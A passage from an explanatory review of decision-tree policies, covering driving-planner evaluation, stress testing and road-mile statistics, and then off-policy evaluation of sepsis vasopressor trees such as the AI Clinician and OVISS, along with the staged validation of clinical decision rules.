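| Extreme, 6 lanes | 13.6 s | 10.1 s | 5.5 s |

ADRD came first in all three settings, but its lead over DiLu is small in the first two and could be due to chance, with only 20 scenarios. The network was trained on 90,000 decisions, or 25 hours of driving, and might do better with more training. ADRD's clearest advantage is speed. Its tree took less than a millionth of a second per decision, while DiLu took 12 to 14 seconds, which is too slow for a real car that needs a decision every second.

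All these results are far below what driving on real roads would require. Each run ended at a time limit or when something dangerous happened. ADRD's runs averaged 25.2 seconds in normal traffic, so the limit was at least that long if it was the same in all settings. In extreme traffic its runs averaged 13.6 seconds, so many of them must have ended because something dangerous happened.

The trees also grew quickly as traffic became denser. For an aggressive driving style, the depth rose from 10 to 34 as the density went from 0.75 to 1.25 on the simulator's scale. The main tests used higher densities, from 2 to 3. At a depth of 34, someone investigating a crash might have to check 34 answers to explain one lane change. The structures may not be strict trees either. The smallest has 49 nodes and 56 branches, while a strict tree with 49 nodes has exactly 48 branches. The extra branches suggest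 that some paths rejoin.

### Predicting where another car is heading

A self-driving car at a junction has to predict whether an oncoming vehicle is about to turn. In *GRIT*, Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021) trained decision trees to do this, using recordings of traffic at three junctions and a roundabout in Germany. The trees output a probability instead of an action, so they are not policies, but a planner would rely on them.

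GRIT first lists the exits that the other vehicle could reach. Each exit has its own tree, which branches on the vehicle's lane, speed, acceleration, angle and distance from other traffic. The tree starts from a likelihood of 0.5 and multiplies it by a weight at each branch. In one example, a vehicle is in the correct lane to go straight on (weight 1.97) but points slightly to the left (weight 0.30), so the final likelihood for "straight on" is 0.291.

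GRIT then combines the likelihoods L with how common each exit is, using Bayes' rule:

P(exit | measurements) = L(measurements | exit) · P(exit) / sum of the same product over all exits

In another example, the likelihoods are 0.049 for going straight and 0.924 for turning left, a ratio of about 1 to 19. But vehicles on this approach go straight almost five times as often as they turn, so the final probabilities are 20% for going straight and 80% for turning left.

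Brewitt and colleagues used the solver Z3 to check whether the trees' predictions make sense for every possible input. They proved that a vehicle in the left-turn lane always gets "turn left" as its most likely exit. The matching claim for the straight-on lane failed. In the counterexample, described above, the vehicle is in that lane but is angled to the left and slowing down long before the junction. The researchers decided the tree was right and their requirement was wrong. They then proved a weaker claim, that "straight on" always gets a probability above 20% in that lane.

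They also tested two general requirements on all 47 trees. The first was that being in the correct lane for an exit should never lower that exit's likelihood, which held for 43 trees. The second was that if a vehicle has stopped with nothing stationary in front of it, oncoming traffic should not lower the likelihood of an exit that crosses the oncoming lane. This held for 44 trees. Each check took about 65 milliseconds per tree.

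These proofs rule out certain absurd predictions, but they do not show that the predictions are accurate. Accuracy can only be tested on recordings of real vehicles, where a neural network was the most accurate method overall. GRIT matched it at two locations and was slightly worse at the other two. GRIT's trees are also specific to the locations in the training data, so a car would need new trees for a new junction.

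### Why the simulated traffic decides the result

The simplest way to test a planner is to show it a recorded drive and compare its proposed path with the one the human driver took. This is an open-loop test, because the planner's choices have no effect on what it sees next. A closed-loop test repeats the following cycle, often ten times a second:

1. The planner receives the positions and speeds of the vehicles and chooses a path.
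2. A controller turns the path into steering and acceleration, and the simulator moves the car.
3. The simulator moves the other vehicles, and the cycle starts again.

The third step requires a model of other drivers. The simplest option is to replay their recorded movements. But if the tested car brakes earlier than the original driver, a replayed car behind may hit it. Many simulators therefore control the other vehicles with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which makes them slow down for the vehicle ahead. These vehicles still follow the middle of their lane and do not make room for a car coming from the side.

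In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured how much this choice matters. They replaced the IDM traffic in nuPlan, a widely used test built on recorded drives, with vehicles controlled by a neural network that imitates human driving. The new vehicles can swerve slightly, give way and cut in. Their movements were closer to the recordings than those of the IDM vehicles on every measure of realism in the study.

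They then ran the same planners in both kinds of traffic. The main rule-based planner was PDM-Closed, which uses IDM to generate several paths along the lane, simulates each one, and picks the path with the best score. It is not a decision tree, but it shows how written rules perform in such tests. Planners are scored out of 100, based on collisions, near misses, comfort and progress. The "hard" set contains unusual and difficult situations.

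| Planner | Random set, IDM traffic | Random set, learned traffic | Hard set, IDM traffic | Hard set, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| IDM (rules) | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
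| Replay of the human drive | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

On the hard set, PDM-Closed scores 6 points higher than Diffusion-Planner in the old IDM traffic and 8 points lower in the new traffic, so someone choosing between them would pick a different planner depending on the simulator. Peng and colleagues suggest that rule-based planners benefit from the simplicity of IDM traffic. PDM-Closed also uses IDM itself, so the other vehicles in the old test follow rules much like its own.

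The pattern has exceptions. PDM-Closed still scores highest of these planners on the random set in the new traffic, and RasterModel's scores fell slightly even though it is a learned planner.

The new traffic may also be biased. Like several of the learned planners, it imitates recorded human driving. Only the vehicles that interact most with the tested car react to it, and the others replay their recorded movements to save computing time. A planner that drives safely but unlike the original human is therefore more likely to meet vehicles that do not react to it. This could partly explain why the replayed human drive does so well in the new traffic, and why it scored below PDM-Closed in the old traffic.

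Average scores also hide serious failures. A planner gets zero in a scenario if, for example, it has a severe collision, leaves the road or makes almost no progress. In the new traffic, PDM-Closed scored zero in 19% of the hard scenarios and Diffusion-Planner in 16%. Teams testing decision-tree driving policies should report such failures separately and use more than one kind of traffic. ADRD's results come from a single simulator, so nobody knows whether it would keep its lead after a similar change in traffic.

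### Searching for likely crashes

Random simulation is a slow way to find rare failures, as the cart-and-pole tree with 12 failures in 100 million starts showed. Adaptive stress testing searches for them deliberately. The driving policy stays fixed while a second algorithm controls the disturbances, such as the movements of other drivers and errors in the sensors. Let x be a sequence of disturbances, p(x) its probability and E the set of sequences that end in a crash. The aim is to

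maximise p(x), subject to x ∈ E.

The search for crashes can use reinforcement learning, with a reward for causing a crash and a higher reward if the events leading to it are likely. Without the higher reward for likely events, the search would mostly find unrealistic cases, such as a driver who swerves at random until something hits him.

Crashes found by a search algorithm in simulation can be hard to interpret. In one simulated pedestrian crossing, the algorithm chooses six numbers every 0.2 seconds, so a crash after three seconds is described by a list of 90 numbers. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) presents a method that searches for a readable rule instead of a single crash. The rules use signal temporal logic, which extends ordinary comparisons with "always" and "eventually" over a stated period of time.

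Their program starts with 1,000 random rules. It simulates runs that satisfy each rule and prefers rules whose runs crash and are likely to occur. It then copies the best rules, changes parts of some, combines parts of others, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

The policy under test was a version of IDM with added rules for turning left across oncoming traffic. The program found these descriptions of crashes, each for a different starting situation:

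| Situation | What the rule describes | Runs that crashed under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn, slow oncoming car | the other car accelerates hard at the start | 96.8% |
| Left turn, faster oncoming car | the other car turns on its signal but drives straight on | 99.4% |
| Left turn, very fast oncoming car | the other car signals or brakes hard at the start | 16.4% |
| Pedestrian crossing | the pedestrian's speed changes slightly and steadily | 100% |
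| Pedestrian crossing, noisy sensors | similar, with a constant error in the pedestrian's measured speed | 100% |

For comparison, the researchers made all disturbances more frequent and sampled them at random. Crashes occurred in 0.8% of runs with the slow oncoming car and 13% of runs at the first pedestrian crossing.

A readable rule is especially useful when the policy is readable too. The second rule in the table shows that the car fails because it relies on the other driver's turn signal. An engineer could add a question about whether the other car is also slowing down, then repeat the search to check whether the new question makes the car wait too long or fail in some other way.

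The search depends on the probabilities that the researchers supply. Corso and Kochenderfer assigned a probability of 1 in 1,000 per time step to both a misleading turn signal and hard acceleration, so two consecutive steps of hard acceleration have a probability of 1 in a million. These figures are assumptions, so the method can rank failures but can't measure how often they happen on real roads.

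### How many road miles would be enough

Road tests expose a driving policy to the behavior of real drivers, but serious crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes a great deal of driving. Human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a self-driving fleet would have to cover 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is no higher. A fleet of 200 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need 30 years.

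If one fatal crash occurs during testing, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the fleet needs 470 million miles. Showing that the car is better than a human driver takes even longer when the difference is small. If the car's true fatal crash rate is 20% lower, the fleet would typically need about 7 billion miles before the upper bound fell below the human rate, and would have about 56 fatal crashes in that time. Brewitt and colleagues also cite a requirement on the order of billions of miles.

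If engineers move a threshold after a crash, the earlier test miles were driven under a different policy. With a tree, they can list exactly which states now get a different action, and they can argue that most of the evidence still applies. But the changed action may lead the car into states it never reached before, so engineers can't tell from the old miles whether the new tree is safe.

The type of road matters as well, because a million miles on an empty motorway include no left turns across oncoming traffic and so would not reveal the fault with the turn signal. Only turns in which another driver signals wrongly can show whether the car handles a wrong signal, just as only injured patients count towards n for the C-Spine Rule.

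Road tests measure common events much better than rare ones. If minor collisions happened once every 500,000 miles, a fleet could show that it matched this rate by driving 1.5 million miles without one. Engineers could also count hard braking and near misses, which are even more frequent. However, a policy can brake gently on almost every trip and still fail badly in a rare situation, so these counts can't replace evidence about fatal crashes. Vehicle approval depends on how well proofs, stress tests and road tests support each other.

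None of the projects described here reports a learned tree controlling a car on a public road. ICCTs have driven laboratory robots, and ADRD has driven only in a simulator. Companies could be using learned trees without disclosing it, but there is no public record of miles or crashes to judge them by.

### When the tree receives the wrong facts

In all these projects, the trees received much better information than a real car has. The simulators gave the ICCTs and ADRD the vehicles' positions and speeds directly. GRIT's data came from drones that filmed junctions from above, so lorries didn't block the view. On a road, a tree gets the gaps between vehicles and their speeds from sensors and neural networks, which can get a distance wrong or miss an object.

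Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning*, describe a system whose logical decisions depend on what its neural networks detect. The networks turn camera images into facts about each object, such as its type, distance, speed and direction. A language model then suggests three to six driving rules for the current moment, and a logic solver settles conflicts between them by a fixed order of priority, with emergencies first. If the networks miss a pedestrian, the solver has no fact about that pedestrian and can validly deduce from the remaining facts that the car should keep going.

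The system also writes new rules as it drives, so nobody can review them in advance as they could a tree from ADRD. Its reported collision rate of 0.07% comes from nuScenes, a set of recorded drives that Peng and colleagues classify as an open-loop test. This rate therefore does not show what would happen after the car left the recorded path.

A proof about a decision tree is useful, but it covers only part of the risk. Suppose it shows that the car never crashes as long as every reading is accurate to within 1 m. If perception errors break that condition on one trip in 10,000, the car could still crash on up to one trip in 10,000. To show by testing that such errors affect fewer than one trip in a million, engineers would need three million trips without an error of this kind. The car could hand control to a person when its sensors disagree, but this works only if the car detects the problem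 and the person is ready to take over.

Tests also have to include errors that persist from one reading to the next, as real errors often do, and not just independent random noise, which is convenient to add. Suppose a camera system misses a pedestrian in 1% of images. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing her in ten images in a row would be 1 in 10²⁰. But if the system misses her because she is wearing dark clothes at night, it will probably miss her in the next nine images too, so the chance of ten misses in a row is closer to 1 in 100.

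## Estimating a treatment tree's effect from past patient records

Researchers can use detailed hospital records to estimate how a treatment tree would have performed on patients whose care was decided in another way. This is called off-policy evaluation. It is useful because doctors can't test a tree in simulation, as engineers can with a driving policy. No simulated patient is accurate enough, and using an unproven tree on real patients just to find out whether it harms them would be unethical. The estimates can help doctors choose what to test in a trial, but they rest on assumptions that nobody can fully check from the records.

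### Why researchers can't just replay the records

Each patient's record shows the outcome only of the treatment that patient received. If a tree recommends epinephrine for a patient who received vasopressin and died, nobody knows whether epinephrine would have saved her. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) starts from the same problem.

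An obvious shortcut is to compare patients whose doctors happened to follow the tree with patients whose doctors did something else. This fails because doctors treat sicker patients differently. Here are invented figures for a drug that works:

| Illness | Received the drug | Died | No drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
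| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both severity groups. But across all patients, 33% of those who received it died, compared with 18% of those who didn't, because doctors gave it mostly to people with severe illness. This is called confounding, which occurs when something that affects both the treatment and the outcome, here severity, distorts the comparison.

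Researchers can correct for severity if the records contain it. They also need overlap, meaning that every kind of patient had a real chance of getting each treatment the tree might choose. If doctors had given the drug to all 100 severe patients, the data would include no severe patients without it, so researchers could not estimate the death rate for severe patients who don't get the drug.

### Weights, predictions and the doubly robust score

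Importance weighting can estimate how many of the 200 patients would have died if all had received the drug. It counts a treated patient for more if patients like her rarely got the drug. Mild patients had a 20% chance of getting it, so each treated one counts as 1/0.2 = 5 patients. Severe patients had an 80% chance, so each treated one counts as 1.25. One treated mild patient and 32 treated severe patients died, so the weighted number of deaths is 1 × 5 + 32 × 1.25 = 45 out of 200, or 22.5%. The same calculation for "no drug" gives 30%, so the drug does save lives.

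Outcome modelling uses predictions instead. Among the treated patients, 5% of those with mild illness and 40% of those with severe illness died. Applying these rates to all 200 patients also gives an overall death rate of 22.5%.

The two methods agree here because severity has only two values and the table gives every rate exactly. Real patients differ in dozens of ways, so weighting needs a statistical model of the doctors' choices, and outcome modelling needs one of the risk of death. Weighting fails if its model is wrong, and its estimates become very noisy when some treatments were rare. Outcome modelling gives less noisy estimates, but its predictions can be far off for the kinds of patients who seldom got the treatment being evaluated.

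The doubly robust score combines the two. For patient i, with measurements xᵢ, treatment aᵢ and outcome yᵢ (1 for death, 0 for survival), the score for treatment a is

Γᵢ(a) = m(xᵢ, a) + (1[aᵢ = a] / e(a | xᵢ)) · (yᵢ − m(xᵢ, a))

Here m is the predicted risk of death under treatment a, and e is the estimated chance that a similar patient gets a. The term 1[aᵢ = a] equals 1 if the patient received a and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the predicted risk plus a weighted correction for the prediction's error, which applies only to patients who received a because their outcome under a is known.

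Take an invented patient in shock who is already on norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. The model predicts a 40% risk of death if she stays on norepinephrine alone, 45% with added vasopressin and 35% with added epinephrine. Patients like her have a 20% chance of getting epinephrine. She got it and survived, so her scores are:

- norepinephrine alone: 0.40
- added vasopressin: 0.45
- added epinephrine: 0.35 + (0 − 0.35)/0.2 = −1.40

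If she had died, the last score would have been 0.35 + 0.65/0.2 = 3.60. Neither score is a probability or means much for her alone. But if 20% of many similar patients get epinephrine and 35% of those die, the scores average 0.35, which is the right answer.

The average also stays right if only one of the two models is wrong, hence the name. If the true risk is still 35% but the model predicts 25%, the correction adds the missing 10 points. If the prediction is right but the estimated chance of treatment is 10% instead of 20%, the corrections average to zero. If both are wrong in these ways, the result is 0.25 + (0.2/0.1) × 0.10 = 0.45, 10 points too high. The score doesn't correct for a confounder missing from the records, because both models leave it out.

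### Fitting a tree to the scores

Once every patient has a score for every treatment, a program can look for the tree π with the lowest average score:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ Γᵢ(π(xᵢ)) over all trees up to a chosen depth.

CART, as used on the driver's log, would copy what the doctors did. This search instead looks for the treatments with the lowest estimated death rate, whether or not doctors usually chose them. Here are four invented patients, with the first as above:

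| Patient | Drug dose so far | Received | Outcome | Score, norepinephrine alone | Score, epinephrine added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | epinephrine | survived | 0.40 | −1.40 |
| B | 0.10 | norepinephrine alone | died | 1.15 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.30 | norepinephrine alone | survived | −0.40 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.50 | epinephrine | died | 0.55 | 1.50 |

Giving everyone norepinephrine alone has an average score of 0.43, and giving everyone epinephrine has an average of 0.21. The best one-question tree adds epinephrine if the dose is at most 0.2. Its average score is −0.24, which corresponds to an estimated death rate of −24%.

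Scoring a treatment tree on the same patients used to fit it tends to overstate its benefit, because the search favors questions that happen to match patients who did well by chance with the treatment they received. In a small sample, the estimate can be impossibly high. With thousands of patients the error is smaller, but it's easier to miss because the result looks plausible. To avoid this error, researchers use cross-fitting. They divide the patients into, say, five parts, fit a tree on four, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has served once as the test, then average the results.

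### A two-level tree for septic shock

In septic shock, an infection leads to dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors usually start with norepinephrine and may then add vasopressin or epinephrine, but trials have not established which patients need a second drug. In *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the options using a Boston hospital's records from the MIMIC-IV database. They treated the choice as a single decision in the first three hours of shock, with death in hospital within 14 days as the outcome. They adjusted for 24 measurements taken beforehand, such as age, blood pressure and the drug dose so far.

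Of the 2,415 patients in the analysis, 1,394 stayed on norepinephrine alone (38.1% died), 683 also got vasopressin (53.8% died), and 338 got epinephrine, some of them with vasopressin as well (44.7% died). After adjustment, adding epinephrine for everyone appeared to lower the death rate by 9.66 percentage points compared with norepinephrine alone (95% interval, 0.11 to 19.36 points lower). Because the crude death rate was higher with epinephrine than with norepinephrine alone, this apparent benefit depends on how well the adjustment accounts for the epinephrine patients being sicker.

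Zhang and colleagues then fitted a tree of depth two. It splits first on the norepinephrine-equivalent dose, a single number that combines the doses of all the patient's blood-pressure drugs.

- If the highest dose in the previous six hours was at most 0.16 μg/kg/min:
  - age 60 or under: norepinephrine alone
  - over 60: add epinephrine
- If it was higher:
  - mean arterial pressure at most 57 mm Hg: add vasopressin
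  - above 57 mm Hg: add epinephrine

The tree would give epinephrine to 65% of the patients, while the doctors gave it to 14%. These are the estimated death rates:

| Policy | Estimated death rate |
|---|---|
| Tree, scored on the patients used to fit it | 27.87% |
| Tree, cross-fitted | 37.89% |
| Epinephrine added for everyone | 37.01% |
| Norepinephrine alone for everyone | 46.67% |
| Vasopressin added for everyone | 48.28% |
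| What the doctors did | 47.31% |

On the fitting data, the tree seems to outperform the doctors by more than 19 points. Cross-fitting removes about half of that advantage. The remaining advantage is slightly smaller than that of adding epinephrine for everyone, a rule with no branches. Splitting on dose, age and blood pressure therefore added no benefit that this study could detect. The study gives no interval for the cross-fitted tree, so it can't show that the tree is worse than the constant rule either.

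In their discussion section, Zhang and colleagues mistakenly write that always adding epinephrine did worse than the doctors' selective practice. In their results, always adding it had the lower death rate, 37.01% against 47.31%.

The estimate for the doctors can be roughly checked against their patients' known outcomes. The crude death rates, weighted by group size, average about 43.5%, nearly four percentage points below the estimate. The study reweights its data to account for patients who left or changed hospital, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, four points is more than four times the difference between the tree and the constant rule.

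These results don't justify giving everyone epinephrine. The benefit did not replicate when Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole analysis on 568 patients from eICU, a database covering more than 200 American hospitals. The average effect of epinephrine there was an increase of 0.73 points. Only 71 of these patients had received epinephrine, and the interval runs from a 26-point decrease to a 28-point increase, so the second database doesn't rule out a benefit or a serious harm.

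The most consistent result came from patients on less than 0.25 μg/kg/min, a group the researchers had chosen in advance from a guideline. Epinephrine appeared to lower their death rate by 10.87 points in Boston and 13.72 in eICU, although both intervals include zero. At higher doses, the estimated death rate with epinephrine was 8.28 points lower in one database and 23.76 points higher in the other.

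Timing is also a problem. A patient who died in the first hour had little time to receive a second drug, so her death was usually counted in the norepinephrine-only group. When Zhang and colleagues counted only deaths after the three-hour window, the average benefit fell to 8.68 points and its interval included zero.

The researchers do not offer the tree as a rule for treating patients. It sends people over 60 towards epinephrine, although a comparison of trials found that heart attacks and poor circulation in the limbs were more common with epinephrine than with similar drugs. The tree is also unstable, like the ones grown from the driver's log. When the researchers refitted it on random resamples of the patients, the most common first question appeared in only about 20% of the new trees.

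### Why long sequences of decisions are harder to judge

The septic-shock tree makes one decision per patient. A policy that decides every hour needs a weight for the whole sequence, which is the product of the weights at each step:

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π is the new policy's probability of the recorded action and b is the doctors' probability. A tree always picks one action, so a single disagreement with the doctors makes a patient's whole weight zero. Suppose the doctors have a 90% chance of choosing the tree's action each hour. Only 8% of patients follow the tree for 24 hours, and each of them counts as about 12.5 patients. Over 120 hours, about three patients in a million follow it, and each counts as roughly 310,000. A database of 10,000 patients would probably contain no one who followed the tree for that long.

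Many researchers use weighted importance sampling, which divides the weighted sum of outcomes by the total weight instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded outcomes, but it may still depend on very few patients. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², roughly measures how many. For four patients with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 97, it is about 1.06.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 0.21% in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients, which would be about 270 patients if it applied to the whole registry. The researchers considered this far too low for any method based on importance weights. They relied mainly on fitted Q evaluation, which works backwards from the outcome and predicts the policy's total reward one step at a time. This avoids multiplying weights but depends on the predictions. Some studies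 take a shortcut and estimate a policy's value from the predictions it was trained on. In the stroke data, that shortcut gave estimated gains 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q evaluation.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

Komorowski and colleagues published the best-known policy of this kind, the AI Clinician, in 2018. It is a lookup table rather than a tree. It sorts patients with sepsis into 750 states by grouping similar measurements, and for each state it picks one of 25 treatment actions, such as a higher or lower dose of fluids and blood-pressure drugs (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023). Its developers concluded that its choices were better on average than human doctors'.

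With 750 states and 25 actions there are 18,750 combinations, and doctors would have used many of them rarely or never. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) reports that when a standard learning algorithm was applied to sepsis records, its policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records included no comparable patients who went untreated, so the algorithm rated the untried option above treatments with known poor results. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) recounts a similar objection from 2019, that common treatments for very ill patients have reliably low scores while rare ones can have high scores by chance.

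Off-policy evaluation may fail to catch a harmful policy. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the example of a policy that never treats critical patients. Doctors almost always treat these patients, so their records conflict with the policy and get weights near zero, and their deaths barely affect the estimate. If 10 of 100 patients were critical and six of them died under treatment, a policy of treating nobody would be judged almost entirely on the other 90. The researchers chose not to use statistical off-policy evaluation.

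End-of-life care can also confound the estimate. When a family agrees to stop intensive treatment, doctors reduce the drugs and the patient usually dies soon after, so the low doses may look like the cause of death. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) reports that a standard measure of prediction error failed to detect a fault caused by this "palliative confounder". Zhang and colleagues partly guarded against this confounding by excluding patients already receiving comfort care when shock began.

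Later versions of the AI Clinician did not settle the dispute. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) presents AI Clinician II, which scored higher than both the doctors and the original under three evaluation methods. But to calculate one of those scores, the researchers had to limit each patient's weight to between 10⁻³⁰ and 10¹⁰, a range wide enough for one patient to outweigh all the others. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* concludes that reliable comparisons are still hard to make because newer methods also depend on off-policy evaluation. The 2026 work on language-model treatment policies depends on it too, since the claim that these policies outperform clinicians is based on a doubly robust estimate from old intensive-care records.

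### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) tested the approach more widely in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), which examined when doctors should add vasopressin to norepinephrine. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy on records from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the policy could start vasopressin or wait. It lost 20 points if the patient died and gained between one and three for each hour of survival and for certain improvements in blood pressure, blood tests and organ function.

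The researchers then applied the fixed policy to 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals:

| | Doctors | OVISS policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 μg/kg/min | 0.20 μg/kg/min |

The policy's expected reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors', with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. The separate parts of the reward differed by 25 to 35 points each, so the overall figure is not their sum and cannot be converted into a number of lives saved.

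In a second analysis, Kalimouttou and colleagues compared hours in which the doctors' action matched the policy with hours in which it didn't, adjusting for the patient's condition. Matching was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds ratio was 0.47 for needing kidney support and 1.00 for mechanical ventilation.

This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the septic-shock tree, because the policy stayed fixed and the external cohorts were large. But the result depended on choices made during training and analysis. With a slightly lower weight on distant rewards, the odds ratio rose to 0.91 and its interval included 1. The benefit was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or when they gave the parts of the reward equal weight.

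Overlap was also limited. Both the policy and the doctors would start vasopressin in 2,362 patients, but they chose the same hour in only 14%. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for intensive-care doctors, points out that weighted importance sampling gives little weight to cases where the policy and the doctors disagree, which are probably the difficult ones. The training method also did not penalize actions that doctors had never taken in a given state.

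The review also questions the reward. A patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours scores 24 points for survival, the same as one who dies there after 44 hours (44 − 20 = 24). Despite these concerns, The Bottom Line favours testing such a policy at the bedside, with a person checking its decisions.

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, add that the records used for OVISS lacked important confounders, such as whether the patient had received the right antibiotics and whether doctors had removed the source of infection. They also object to the simple rules that OVISS beat. One of these adds vasopressin only when the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7 μg/kg/min, far above the 0.25 to 0.5 at which guidelines suggest adding it. Murray and colleagues would have compared the policy with a threshold of 0.25. They also think the apparent benefit is larger than trials would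 suggest, since pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04.

Zhang and colleagues used two of the same databases and got different results. In the Boston records, adding vasopressin at doses below 0.25 μg/kg/min was associated with a death rate 7.26 points higher, though the interval narrowly included zero. At higher doses, the death rate was 4.85 points lower. OVISS started vasopressin in the Boston patients at a median dose of 0.16, in the range where Zhang and colleagues' estimate suggests harm. The two studies define the decision and the patients differently, so they don't directly contradict each other. But a doctor would need to know why the results differ before using either, and the records alone may not explain it.

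In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah comments that OVISS does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. Hospitals in Utah and Idaho are running a randomised trial that can answer part of the underlying question. It compares two dose thresholds for starting vasopressin, 0.1 and 0.4 μg/kg/min, according to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*. Each arm is in effect a decision tree with one split, at its dose threshold.

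### Checks to ask for

When a treatment tree has a large estimated benefit, the first thing to check is overlap, which depends less on the total number of patients than on how many at each leaf actually received the treatment recommended there. In the septic-shock study, the leaf for patients over 60 on low doses held 792 people. If 14% of them got epinephrine, as in the whole group, the estimate for that leaf rests on about 111 patients. The researchers had also removed 620 of the 3,035 patients because their estimated chance of getting some treatment was below 1% or above 99%. When they kept these patients in, the apparent benefit of epinephrine at low doses grew from 10.87 to 18.96 points, so the estimate depends heavily on patients for whom the data offer little comparison between treatments.

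The estimate should come from patients whose records were not used to build the tree or to choose it from among candidates. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, trained 69,120 models to set ventilators for patients with covid-19 and derived 138,240 policies from them. At first, 17,182 policies performed well. When the researchers changed the balance between short-term and final outcomes in the evaluation, 44% of those performed poorly. A team that had published only its best result could easily have picked one of them.

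The results should also include a score for giving each available action to every patient, and one for any simple threshold that doctors already use. If the tree can't beat the best of these on held-out patients, its branches have no demonstrated value. It also helps to score an obviously bad policy the same way, such as treating no one in shock. If that policy scores well, the tree's good score isn't evidence that the tree works. The 2026 work on the palliative confounder suggests a related test of whether the tree recommends more urgent treatment as shock gets worse.

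Evidence from another hospital is most useful when researchers apply the tree there with its thresholds unchanged. Refitting everything on the new records, as Zhang and colleagues did, shows whether the average effects are similar, but it doesn't test the published tree. Treatment practice can differ a lot between hospitals. In OVISS, doctors in the Pittsburgh hospital system typically started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.6 μg/kg/min, compared with 0.14 in the Californian one, so a threshold that fits one system may rarely matter in the other.

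That leaves confounders missing from the records. The E-value measures how strong one would have to be to explain away a result. If R is the risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1, then

E = R + √(R(R − 1)).

Death was common in OVISS, so a standard approximation of the risk ratio is the square root of the odds ratio of 0.81, which is 0.9. Its inverse is 1.11, which gives an E of 1.46, the value reported in the study. A hidden factor that raised both the chance of matching the policy and the chance of surviving by 46% could therefore account for the whole benefit. E is only about 1.27 for the end of the interval nearest to no effect, and good antibiotic treatment and closer attention from staff might plausibly have effects of that size. For low-dose epinephrine, Zhang and colleagues report an E of 2.19 for the estimate but 1.00 for the end of its interval, so chance alone could explain the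 result.

A high E-value does not prove that a result is sound. In the stroke registry, one choice of reward produced an apparent improvement with an E-value of 18.37 and a p-value of 0.0002. But *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* does not present this as a real benefit, and five families of algorithms showed no improvement when the researchers judged them all by a common reward.

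## Testing clinical decision rules on new patients and in hospitals

Estimates from old records depend on what doctors chose to do and what they wrote down. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by fixing a rule in advance and testing it on patients who arrive later. Emergency medicine has an established sequence of steps for testing short diagnostic rules this way, and the Canadian C-Spine Rule has been through most of them. Treatment trees are harder to test because each treatment changes the patient's condition before the tree's next decision.

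### From derivation to updating

A literature review from 2019, *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, divides the work into stages. Four of them matter most here:

1. Derivation: researchers record findings and outcomes for one group of patients and choose the questions that best predict the outcome.
2. External validation: they apply the fixed rule to other patients, from a later period, another place or a different kind of clinic.
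3. Impact study: some hospitals start using the rule while others carry on as before, and researchers compare care and outcomes.
4. Updating: if the rule performs poorly on new patients, researchers adjust it and validate it again.

Many rules never get past the first stage. Stiell and Wells (1999), in *Methodologic Standards for the Development of Clinical Decision Rules in Emergency Medicine*, warn that many statistically derived rules perform badly in a new population, and that very few have been shown to change practice. One reason rules perform badly in new populations is overfitting, which means they fit chance patterns in the first group of patients. Overfitting accounted for about half of the septic-shock tree's apparent benefit.

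### Missed injuries and unnecessary scans

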